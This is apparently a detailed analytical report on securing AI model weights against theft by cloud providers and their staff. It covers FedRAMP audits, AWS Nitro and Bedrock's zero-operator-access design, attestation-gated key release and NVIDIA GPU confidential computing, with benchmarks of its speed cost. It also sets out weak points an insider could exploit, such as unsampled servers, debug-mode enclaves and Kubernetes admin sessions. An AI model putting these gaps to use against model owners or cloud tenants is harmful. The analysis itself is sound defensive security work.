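FedRAMP is replacing much of this process. Under its new route, 20x, a provider shows how its practices meet a set of security indicators and no longer needs an agency sponsor. In the first trial, providers moved from yearly snapshots to reporting on their security almost in real time, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). The new rules become compulsory in January 2027. A trial of 20x for the most sensitive class of services should take place between October 2026 and March 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026 consolidated rules* (2026).

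Assessors now have to examine the technical measures instead of relying on documents or screenshots. In its guidance, FedRAMP also tells them to question the provider's engineers and verify the answers. But it forbids them to enforce any requirement it has not written down. This restriction answers Bergin's complaint about missing standards, but it may also discourage an assessor from pursuing a question the rules did not foresee, such as where the unscreened staff live.

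FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the average review time had fallen from a year to under 30 days because almost all staff now work on assessments, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). Former staff told ProPublica that the programme, with about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, had become little more than a rubber stamp. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team that finishes within a month will rarely have time for a review as long as that of GCC High, where reviewers spent 480 hours and did not get past one service. FedRAMP was hiring cloud security engineers again by May 2026, according to its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

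### The case for audits

The GCC High review is also some of the best evidence that audits are useful. One reviewer told the Justice Department that whenever the team had seen inside one of Microsoft's black boxes, it had found a problem. If Amazon and Google did supply the diagrams that Microsoft could not, the review also showed a difference between providers that could have helped customers choose. FedRAMP failed mainly when it had to act on what it had found.

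Continuous monitoring makes it harder for a provider to meet requirements only around the time of the yearly audit. It works best for problems that software can measure, such as missing updates or an open network port. It would probably not have revealed the use of escorts, because all their sessions followed the procedure.

Audits also produce written statements that someone can be held liable for. FedRAMP (2026) holds providers responsible for the accuracy of their whole package, including information an assessor supplied. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their security, and the act lets the government recover up to three times its losses. In December 2025 the department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors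 have not charged Accenture. A private tenant cannot use the act to recover its own losses, but it could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract. It would have a weak case over a plan like Microsoft's, where the problem was mostly what the company left out.

It is harder to establish whether certified providers suffer fewer breaches. Storm-0558 stole email from GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, while GCC had FedRAMP authorisation, but one case is weak evidence about certified providers in general. Simply comparing breach rates would be misleading, because companies that can afford certification can also afford better security. They are also often more attractive targets, and companies with better logs discover more of their breaches. Most known breaches involve outsiders, so even if certified providers clearly had fewer breaches, that would not show that certification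 protects a tenant from the provider's own staff.

Assessors also depend on their clients, because providers choose and pay them. A former official compared FedRAMP's arrangement to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos denies that a client can buy its approval, and FedRAMP (2026) permanently bars an assessor whose recognition it has revoked twice. Private SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits have the same weakness, since providers choose and pay those auditors too.

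### Why an audit cannot rule out a theft ordered by management

An audit can give good evidence about a routine practice. If the auditor watched repairs, chose the samples and compared the tickets with the recordings, a tenant can reasonably believe that two people usually attend when someone opens a server. This gives the tenant some protection against a careless provider or a single dishonest technician.

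An executive who wants the weights needs to break the rule only once. He can wait until the auditor has left and order his staff to give the repair ticket the right approvals. Auditors also usually draw their samples from lists that the provider supplies, so they cannot select a server missing from the inventory. Employees may be able to conceal problems without senior management's help. In the Accenture case, prosecutors allege that the employee hid deficiencies from the assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations.

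A tenant with strong audit rights can make this harder by arriving unannounced, choosing the servers itself and checking the provider's records against its own. If a machine it rents went offline for 40 minutes and there is no repair ticket, the provider has to explain why. But an administrator who reads memory through the hypervisor doesn't need to take the machine offline. The threat of prosecution for lying to an auditor also adds little deterrence, because an executive who orders the theft of a trade secret is already risking prison.

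## How Amazon removes its own operators' access

Amazon builds servers that give its staff no access to customers' data, which is meant to make audits for staff misuse less important. A commenter cited this design to dispute Habryka's claim that a team at Amazon could extract Claude's weights.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, introduced a server design called the Nitro System in 2017, and all its modern rented servers use it. AWS says that no person or system can log in to these servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and that even its most privileged operators cannot get around this restriction.

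### The parts of a Nitro server

On a traditional cloud server, the main processor runs the customers' virtual machines alongside the provider's software for storage, networking and administration. Amazon split up these jobs and moved most of them to separate hardware. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts of the resulting system.

The Nitro Cards are circuit boards that Amazon designed. They connect each virtual machine to its storage and the network, and they control the server as a whole. Much of the software Amazon needs to operate the server therefore runs on different hardware from the customer's program.

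The Nitro Hypervisor stays on the main processor. It divides memory and processor cores among the virtual machines and does little else. It has no command line, remote login or interactive debugger. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori contrasts this with typical commercial hypervisors, which give administrators full access. Nitro has no equivalent of the "root" user, who can do anything on an ordinary server.

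The Nitro Security Chip protects the server's firmware, the basic software that runs before anything else, from unauthorised changes. This also lets Amazon rent out bare-metal machines, where the customer controls the whole main processor and could otherwise leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

### What Amazon's staff can still do

Amazon's operators still have to maintain the servers, which they do through administrative interfaces that each carry out a fixed task. Amazon authenticates, authorises and logs every request. According to AWS, none of these interfaces can return customer data.

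Redford and Kuan (2023), two consultants at the British security company NCC Group, reviewed the interfaces for Amazon. They explain in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* that an operator's request carries a token that works only for certain resources and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. A dishonest operator could still cause disruption, but the consultants compare the likely damage to a small hardware failure.

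The design also blocks several actions that would help a thief. An operator cannot install a special software version on one server or move a customer's data to another environment, and there is no emergency procedure for switching the protections off. Nor can operators run commands of their own choosing, because a Nitro server has nowhere to enter them. In Microsoft's escort arrangement, by contrast, an engineer could write any command and an escort would paste it into the system.

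Removing operator access makes debugging less convenient for Amazon. When a rare fault appears on a customer's server, Amazon's engineers cannot examine it there and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate debugging hardware. This is weak evidence that the restriction is real, since engineers with another way in would probably use it.

### Mantle, the engine behind Bedrock

Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out of a virtual machine that a customer runs. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers, Amazon runs the virtual machine itself. Its staff could therefore log in to that machine, as a customer could log in to its own, unless Amazon also removed that access.

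Amazon designed Mantle, the software that runs the models on Bedrock, to eliminate "any technical means" for its operators to reach customer data, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Amazon installs no remote login tools in Mantle. It has to sign each software update, and Mantle verifies the signature before the update can run. The services that handle model weights or customers' prompts must also pass attestation.

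According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models run on Mantle, so this design applies to Claude on Bedrock. It does not apply to servers a developer rents from Amazon to train a model or serve its own customers. Those servers have the Nitro protections, but the developer has to remove the login tools and set up attestation itself.

### Releasing a key only to the expected program

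Since 2022 Amazon has offered a NitroTPM for virtual machines on EC2, its server rental service. This is a virtual version of the security chip that many computers use to record measurements of what they load at startup. In 2025 Amazon added EC2 instance attestation, which gives a virtual machine a signed document listing its measurements. Amazon's key service can check this document before it releases a key. Amazon already offered such checks for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a customer's virtual machine, but enclaves cannot use a GPU and so are of little use for running a large model.

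Suppose a developer wants to run a model on one of Amazon's GPU servers. The developer builds a disk image containing the program that runs the model, with no login tool and no way to alter the program after startup. The build process also produces the image's expected measurement, say a hash beginning with 7c41. The developer then encrypts the weights and writes a policy that allows the key service to release the decryption key only to a server that has the right role in the developer's account and presents that hash.

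When the server starts, the NitroTPM measures what the server loads. The server then sends the key service a document with the resulting hash and Amazon's signature. If the signature is valid and the hash and role match the policy, the service releases the key in a form that only this server can decrypt. The table shows what happens to other requests.

| Who requests the key | What the key service receives | Result |
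|---|---|---|
| The developer's unaltered server | Hash 7c41 and the right role | Releases the key |
| An engineer who added a login tool to the image | A different hash | Refuses |
| A thief using a stolen token on his own laptop | The right role but no attestation document | Refuses |
| A thief running a copy of the image in his own account | Hash 7c41 but the wrong role | Refuses |
| A tenant's administrator who can edit the key policy | Any hash he has added to the policy | Releases the key |
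| Amazon acting as a company | Any document Amazon chooses to sign | Can release the key |

The administrator remains a weak point, because someone has to update the policy whenever the developer releases a new version of the program. The developer can require a second person to approve each update.

Even a developer that runs its own key service outside Amazon has to rely on Amazon's signature to tell a real Nitro server from an imitation.

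In Mantle, Amazon writes the software and signs the updates. If Amazon also decides which measurements are acceptable, attestation can stop a single employee from secretly installing an altered program, but it cannot stop the company from approving one.

### What NCC Group examined

Amazon commissioned NCC Group in late 2022 to check seven claims about Nitro. Amazon claimed, for example, that no employee can log in to a server, that no administrative interface can reach customers' content, and that servers run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan finished the review in April 2023 and concluded that the design supported all seven claims. Liguori quotes their finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" these claims.

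The finding is about the design. Redford and Kuan interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, watched demonstrations by screen sharing, and read internal documents on one of Amazon's systems without taking copies. They did not examine the code in depth or test a running machine, and they wrote that they could not confirm that Amazon had built what the documents describe.

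The review also did not cover the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the firmware or the physical security of the buildings. The hypervisor and the cards provide most of the separation between customers' data, so a programming error in either could expose the weights even if everything in the review is correct.

The review is still better evidence than Amazon's own description. The consultants would probably have noticed a hidden login for senior staff if the documents had included one, and if Amazon had left it out, several engineers would have had to lie about it consistently over weeks of discussion. But the review is weaker evidence than a test in which someone with an operator's rights tries to read a customer's memory.

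The consultants based part of their reasoning on incentives, noting that Amazon's employees have no reason to access customers' data and that doing so would harm the company's business. Hodak had made a similar argument about Microsoft. This argument applies to ordinary maintenance, but not to an executive who has decided that a competitor's model is worth stealing.

The consultants also gave no assurance about later changes, whether Amazon makes them by choice or is forced to, for example by a government order. In 2026 Amazon was still citing the review as independent confirmation of its claims, although it had changed parts of the system since.

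### The proof behind the Nitro Isolation Engine

In 2026, Amazon launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program inside the hypervisor. Only this program can reach the memory, processor registers and devices of a virtual machine. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through a few fixed calls to the engine, so an error outside the engine should not expose a customer's data.

Amazon kept the engine small so that it could prove mathematically that the code works. As long as its assumptions hold, such a proof covers every possible case, including those no one thought to test. The team wrote a specification of what the engine should do, then used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a proof, to show that the code meets the specification.

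Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the team proved:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified call does what its specification says.
- The code never stops with a runtime error.
- The code never reads or writes memory outside the area it should use.

The property most relevant to model weights is the first. In 2025 the team had explained how it proved the confidentiality part, in AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to other researchers. It used a form of what computer scientists call noninterference. Suppose s and t are two possible states of a server, identical except for the private data in virtual machine A. An observer elsewhere on the server, such as virtual machine B, cannot tell them apart, which we can write as s ~ t. The proof has to show that

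if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

for each operation the engine may carry out, where step(s) is the state after that operation. By repeating the argument, the team can cover operations in any number and order. If an operation copied even one bit of A's weights into B's memory, B could then tell some pair of states apart, and the proof would fail.

Wilson says the proof is 330,000 lines long, up from about 260,000 in 2025, but its length mainly shows how much work the team did. Saidi says the proof covers only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. His account is more recent than the 2025 announcement, which claimed correctness for all the engine's operations. He says the team will extend the proof to the other major components that affect security.

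The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler translates the source code faithfully. A processor flaw could expose data even though the proof is valid. Such proofs also usually don't cover timing leaks, for example when one program can infer another's activity from how long a memory access takes.

Wilson compares the engine's proof to that of seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers verified in 2009. The researchers later extended their proof to the compiled program on some processors, so for those processors they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. This suggests that Amazon could remove that assumption too.

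The main limitation for large AI models is that Amazon provides the engine on servers with Graviton5, its own general-purpose processor, while developers usually run their largest models on NVIDIA GPUs or specialised AI chips such as Amazon's Trainium. InfoQ (2026) reported that the first Graviton5 servers were meant for work such as databases, analytics and electronic design. Saidi does not claim that the proof covers servers with GPUs or specialised AI chips. Even if a GPU server had a Graviton5 as its main processor, the properties he lists would not establish that the GPU's own memory is protected.

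Amazon also claims that Nitro keeps its operators out of GPU and Trainium servers, but the public evidence for those servers is mostly Amazon's own descriptions and the NCC Group review. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so it cannot use the Isolation Engine.

When Amazon launched the engine, outsiders could not yet freely inspect its source code and proofs. Saidi wrote that the company planned to make both available to third parties, and InfoQ had reported that customers would get access. Amazon has published a technical paper about the engine. Its engineers also offered other researchers a hands-on tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), at PLDI, a programming languages conference.

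If Amazon releases the proofs, reviewers can use Isabelle to check the steps. They would need to spend most of their time on the specification and the assumptions, because a correct proof of the wrong specification would not protect anyone. They would also need to know that the program on Amazon's servers was built from the published source. A reproducible build, which lets outsiders compile the source into exactly the program in use, would help if the measurements from the servers are genuine.

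### Amazon as the root of trust

Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs its updates and signs the attestation documents. It also runs the key service and guards the building. Amazon could therefore sign a false attestation document itself. With confidential computing based on chips from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, the chip maker vouches for the hardware, so a provider that wanted to fake an attestation would need the chip maker's help, a stolen key or a successful attack on the chip.

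Stealing weights this way would still be hard to keep secret. An Amazon executive could not copy a server's memory by logging in or by persuading one operator to do it. The executive would need engineers to write a hypervisor that copies the memory, reviewers to approve the change and others to sign and deploy it. Redford and Kuan concluded that no malicious individual could insert an unauthorised function, even with an operator's or a Nitro developer's access. But a change ordered by management would be authorised. The main obstacle would then be that many people would know about it, and any of them might report it or refuse to take part.

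This makes Habryka's scenario harder to carry out at Amazon than he assumed, at least through software. A team with an executive's approval could still try to physically open a server. NCC Group did not assess that risk, and Amazon defends against it through its own control over who enters the building. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict checks at the perimeter and the entrance. Customers have little opportunity to verify these checks, because AWS's standard service terms (2026) require EC2 users to give up any right of physical access to its servers. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated better terms.

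Amazon does not deny that customers have to trust it. Wilson, a vice president at the company, told an industry conference in 2026 that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". He said engineers have to show that this trust is justified, and he dismissed claims made without assurance as "veneer security". The assurances he cited were the separate hardware, the lack of login tools, the logs, the outside review and a contractual commitment.

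Amazon states in its service terms, which Wilson describes as legally binding, that its staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro servers and no technical means of getting it. This could be easier to enforce than an ordinary promise of confidentiality, because a customer who found a hidden way in might be able to show a breach without proving that anyone had used it. But the customer would still have to find the way in, and Amazon controls most of the evidence.

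In the same terms, Amazon also promises not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer's products, which bears even more directly on Habryka's concern. If Amazon copied Claude's weights to improve its own models, it would presumably break both promises.

There is also a practical argument for Amazon's approach, which is that its tenants already depend on Amazon for a great deal, and a second company's chip brings its own flaws and signing keys. But a tenant that uses both can arrange the checks so that a thief has to defeat Amazon's controls as well as the chip maker's, whereas with Nitro alone the thief would need only Amazon's cooperation.

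### Who may read prompts on Bedrock

Amazon's promise to exclude its operators also applies to the prompts that customers send to models on Bedrock. Until 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that the search for misuse was fully automated, that no person read prompts or answers, and that Amazon did not store them or pass them to the models' developers.

Data sent to earlier Claude models on Bedrock stayed inside AWS's security boundary, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). This changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers, along with human review, because some patterns of misuse are not visible in a single exchange. Customers who wanted these models on Bedrock had to agree to share the data with Anthropic, and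 AWS warned them that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Securosis, a security research firm, accused Amazon of breaking the promise that had made Bedrock attractive to regulated companies. Amazon had given customers no warning, and one request could change the setting for a whole account. Amazon offered a rule that lets a company block the change, but according to Securosis it published the rule only after the launch. Securosis also found that Anthropic's support page differed from Amazon's description by placing the retained data inside the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data there.

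Amazon has since taken over the review. AWS's *Data retention* says that Bedrock does not currently share prompts or answers with model developers. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside its own boundary, where its staff may read them. Customers must agree to this before using these models, but they can still use Claude Opus 4.8 without any retention.

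Amazon's pages differ on how much its reviewers may read. The current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that software checks all retained traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, and that people may review whatever it flags. The data retention page says Amazon may review the data from any request. Customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon plans to let them hold the encryption keys and keep the retained data in their own storage.

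Amazon still describes Bedrock as having zero operator access, but now "subject to" its checks for misuse and for child sexual abuse material. This is technically possible because the service can save a copy of a conversation elsewhere, so a reviewer can read it without logging in to the machine that runs Claude. In that case, zero operator access applies to the machine running the model, but no longer to everything that passes through it.

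The new rules cover prompts and answers, not weights, which reviewers don't need. Amazon also announced the change and asked customers to agree to it, which someone planning to steal weights would not do. But Amazon changed a service it controls to give its staff access to data that it had previously said no person could read. An operator cannot do this alone, and Amazon would break its service terms if it did this with a developer's weights. The developer would need a way to notice the change, and its main technical check is an attestation that Amazon signs.

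## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs: the Anthropic and Irregular design and its cost

Amazon vouches for its own Nitro servers, whereas confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs relies on the chip makers to vouch for the hardware. A June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic explains how to run a model this way so that the company hosting it cannot read the weights.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says the paper expands on the brief advice about confidential computing in RAND's report on securing model weights. RAND strongly recommends the technology for its two highest security levels. But Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two documents are not independent endorsements.

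The white paper offers principles and a reference design but does not describe Anthropic's own servers. It covers running a finished model, not training one.

### From the developer's storage to the GPU

The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. The developer can then keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief couldn't decrypt them without the key service.

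On the rented server, the provider's software starts a TEE containing the model loader, a program that fetches, decrypts and runs the model. The loader has no network connection of its own and reaches the storage, the key service and the customers through a tunnel that the provider's software operates. The provider can watch or interrupt everything that passes through the tunnel, so the loader has to encrypt anything sensitive before sending it.

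The loader contains no secrets, because the provider can reverse-engineer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend writing it so that it can run many different models. A developer can then release a new model without writing a new loader, which makes it practical to inspect the existing one thoroughly.

Attestation must cover both the loader in its TEE and the GPU before the key service releases the data key. NVIDIA's verification service checks the two attestation reports together, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It normally does this once, at startup, so individual answers are not slowed down.

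After that, the loader decrypts the weights in the processor's TEE and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which also decrypts them, so the weights exist in readable form in two places on the server. The white paper also describes a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator (the GPU or another AI chip) can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes them along encrypted. Fewer programs would then handle the decrypted weights, but NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a driver in the processor's TEE.

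The developer's own storage holds another unencrypted copy of the weights. For models dangerous enough to need RAND's top security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy, or training the model inside a TEE so that even the developer's staff never have access to the weights.

### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place for the key is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to check a TEE's report. But the provider can bypass that service, so a developer worried about the provider as a company has to keep the key elsewhere. The developer could run a key service on its own machine, but it would then have to write the software that checks the reports, and a mistake in that software could let an impostor obtain the key.

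The last option is to run the key service inside a TEE too. RAND's top two levels effectively require this, because keys at those levels must never leave a TEE. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart would erase the key. The developer could keep one TEE running continuously and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but would presumably want copies in several places in case of a power cut.

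The developer should log every decryption, wherever the key is kept. For a particularly risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This seems practical for a model on a few servers, but less so for a popular one whose servers restart throughout the day.

### Approving a software update

Each new version of the loader has a new measurement, and somebody has to decide whether the key service should accept it. The developer wants to know that the new version does not leak weights, and the provider that it does not leak customers' data. The white paper proposes letting both read the source code, or making it public.

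To make sure the program on the server matches the source, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both companies make a reproducible build and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into an image for the TEE. If this isn't possible, the companies can use software to compare the finished program with its source, or rely on a build that outsiders have already checked.

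Suppose version 9 of the loader replaces version 8. Both companies build version 9 and get the same measurement. The developer adds that measurement to the key service's approved list, restarts its servers on version 9 and removes version 8 from the list. An attacker can then no longer get the key by starting version 8, but a server still running version 8 already has the weights in memory, so the developer must also shut that server down.

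The GPU's firmware doesn't go through this process. The developer can refuse a version but has to trust NVIDIA about what is in it.

### The risks in the white paper

Some risks come with the products a developer buys. A chip may leak data through timing or other side effects, a hypervisor flaw may let an attacker forge a report, or a supplier may deliver a component with a back door. The developer can do little about these risks beyond installing fixes promptly, although RAND recommends that developers at SL5 also employ experts to search for unknown flaws.

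A developer can also create risks by building the system badly. For example, TEEs often have a debug mode that lets an operator watch the program inside. If the key service releases the key to a TEE in debug mode, the operator can see whatever the key decrypts.

The tunnel is another weak point because the provider controls the other end. The provider can send the loader malformed replies that appear to come from the key service or an internet address lookup, in the hope of triggering a bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping as much third-party software as possible out of the loader's image, ideally by starting from an empty one. They also warn about the tools used to build the image, citing a 2016 conference talk in which the speakers showed that developers were downloading enclave tools over an unencrypted connection.

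An encryption key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, and a developer that uses the same key for the weights of many large models may exceed that limit.

The white paper treats the accelerator as a single device attached to the server and leaves out the connections between accelerators. This is a significant omission because the largest models don't fit on one GPU.

### Accelerators without their own protection

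Some accelerators cannot encrypt their traffic or sign an attestation report. The white paper gives two ways a developer can still attach one to a TEE on the main processor.

In the first method, the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. It might, for example, accept commands only from the processor cores assigned to the TEE, and create memory areas that one side can write to and only the other can read. In the second method, the TEE is the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator. This needs no special arrangement, but the developer then has to trust everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system.

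Both methods can keep out a remote administrator. But the weights cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone with a recording device on that link could read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" and say it also needs isolation and memory encryption on the accelerator, with debugging switched off.

### How NVIDIA extends the TEE to the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to run the confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU joins that virtual machine.

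1. The operator of the server switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.
2. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key, using a method that doesn't reveal the key to anyone listening.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report. The GPU runs the tenant's programs only if the check succeeds.
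4. The two sides exchange data through the encrypted shared buffers.
5. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU clears its state and destroys the keys.

The encryption also protects against tampering. Each message carries a tag that the receiver recalculates to detect changes to the data. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the counts no longer match and the GPU rejects the message.

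NVIDIA also had to close other ways into the GPU. Data-centre servers contain a small management computer that technicians use to repair them remotely, often with full access to the machine. In confidential mode, this computer can read only basic information about the GPU's health. NVIDIA disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A mode for software developers keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a cautious key service should refuse to release keys to a GPU in that mode.

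NVIDIA says this protects against software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that records traffic on the PCIe link. The company excludes sophisticated physical attacks from this claim, which matters for TEE.fail and other attacks by someone who controls the machine.

### What the GPU encrypts and what it only blocks

On Hopper, the first generation with this protection, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory. A hardware firewall on the PCIe link blocks the main processor from reading this region, and a second firewall blocks other GPUs. The weights are stored there in plaintext, so their protection depends on these firewalls.

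It is less clear whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but it tested speed, not security. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory in one passage, but elsewhere describe the GPU decrypting data that it moves into its protected region. A cautious tenant should assume that data in GPU memory is unencrypted.

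A clearer difference between the generations is the protection of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's own Vera |
| Link to main processor | Encrypted, through shared buffers | Encrypted, through shared buffers; directly with suitable hardware and software | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
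| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, for all 72 GPUs in the rack |
| GPU memory | Access blocked, contents unencrypted | Access blocked, encryption unclear | Protected, but NVIDIA gives few details |

On Hopper, a developer can put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine, but only if it accepts unencrypted traffic between them. When a model answers questions, this traffic usually consists of intermediate results, not weights, so the lack of encryption may put customers' data at greater risk than the weights. However, software that loads the weights onto one GPU and copies them to the others would expose the weights too.

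NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain spanning 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which would cover models too large for eight GPUs. The rack has a lot of data to encrypt. VentureBeat gives its NVLink bandwidth as 260 terabytes per second, twice that of the equivalent Blackwell rack. NVIDIA promises performance close to that of an unprotected rack, but the benchmarks below cover only the two older generations.

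New features also reach customers in stages. NVIDIA's software can automatically replace an encryption key before overuse weakens it, but NVIDIA said in the release notes for one driver version that this did not yet work for single B200 GPUs. Direct encryption between the processor and a Blackwell GPU, which would make the shared buffers unnecessary, was not yet available on the B200 server in the June 2026 benchmark.

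### Who can still get in

NVIDIA offers confidential computing in three forms, and someone still has privileged access in each. With a confidential virtual machine, the provider runs the host and the tenant runs everything inside the virtual machine. The tenant's administrators can log in unless the tenant removes that access.

With confidential containers, each group of containers gets its own small confidential virtual machine, and the tenant manages them with Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers on many servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session with full rights inside such a machine. If the provider runs Kubernetes for the tenant, the administrator may be a provider employee. Schambach and colleagues propose giving keys only to the individual program that needs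 them and disabling the functions that copy its memory. NVIDIA's guarantee for containers also applies only if the management software is under separate control and a policy on what may run is enforced.

The third form, confidential bare metal, is for AI labs that rent whole machines. The lab runs the host software itself, which removes the provider's hypervisor, and the owner of the building stays outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA says the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted", so this form doesn't protect the weights from a dishonest lab employee who administers the host. The lab still needs other controls for that, such as approval by a second person.

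### Speed on an H100

Encrypting and decrypting data takes time, and benchmarks from 2026 differ on how much. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud server with one H100 and ran two fairly small models with the protection on and off. They work at Anonym, a Mozilla company that does not sell the hardware. They switched off the Secure Boot safeguard, so they measured speed on a server that was not fully secured.

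At 10 requests per second, the 7-billion-weight model Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens (pieces of words) a second without protection and 1,239 with it, a drop of 15%. At 5 requests per second, the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, fell 17.5%, from 994 tokens a second to 820.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with protection on, customers waited 21.8% longer for the first token from Mistral and 27.8% longer from Qwen. These figures are probably misleading for normal use. Requests arrived at 10 a second, but in a second test the server never completed more than 1.54 Mistral requests a second. If the requests in the two tests were similar, a long queue must have built up in the first. Even without protection, the average wait was 280 seconds.

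The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, which gives a better idea of the delay. The median Mistral answer took 12% to 16% longer with protection. Qwen's took about 9% longer, except at 32 simultaneous requests, where the protected server had already reached its limit and the unprotected one had not.

Schambach and colleagues measured a larger loss on an H200, a newer Hopper GPU, running the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They report a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%, which tended to shrink as the server handled more requests at once. In the best case, the time between tokens also rose by 35%, which suggests that the overhead figures describe how much faster the unprotected server was. If so, protection reduced throughput by about 26% to 39%.

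### Speed on Blackwell

The most detailed measurements come from the June 2026 Blackwell benchmark. Two Confidential.ai employees wrote it, and their company presumably benefits if the overhead looks low, but they also published unfavourable results and the settings that produced them. They used a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs, and changed only the protection between paired runs.

| GPUs and software | Model | Answer length | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Loss |
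|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard | Qwen3-8B | Not given | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 32 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2,048 tokens | 32 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 256 tokens | 32 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |

In the first row, protection increased the average wait for the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time between later tokens by about 50%. But for a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model on one GPU, with the same number of requests, both times rose by only about 2%.

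The losses measured with MiniMax-M2.7 and long answers are the most reliable, because they are medians of five runs. A second set of five runs with eight GPUs gave a loss of 2.8% instead of 3.6%. The result for short answers comes from a single run and could be off by about two percentage points.

NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell with SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and reported that protected performance was up to 98% of unprotected performance. This best-case figure agrees with the tuned results from Confidential.ai. Neither company is independent, so a developer should repeat the test with its own model and its customers' requests.

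### Where the time goes

The GPU's calculations hardly slow down, because it works on plaintext. The main processor and the GPU lose time when they communicate.

Each time the processor gives the GPU a task, it has to send an encrypted command. This took 15.7 microseconds on the B200, compared with 3.45 without protection. The difference of about 12 microseconds adds up, because a program may send many commands for every step in which the model produces its next tokens. With vLLM, another program for serving models, there were about 185 commands per step:

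185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This overhead made a step about 50% longer than the 4.5 milliseconds it took without protection. Recording a long sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it reduces the overhead, because it needs far fewer messages.

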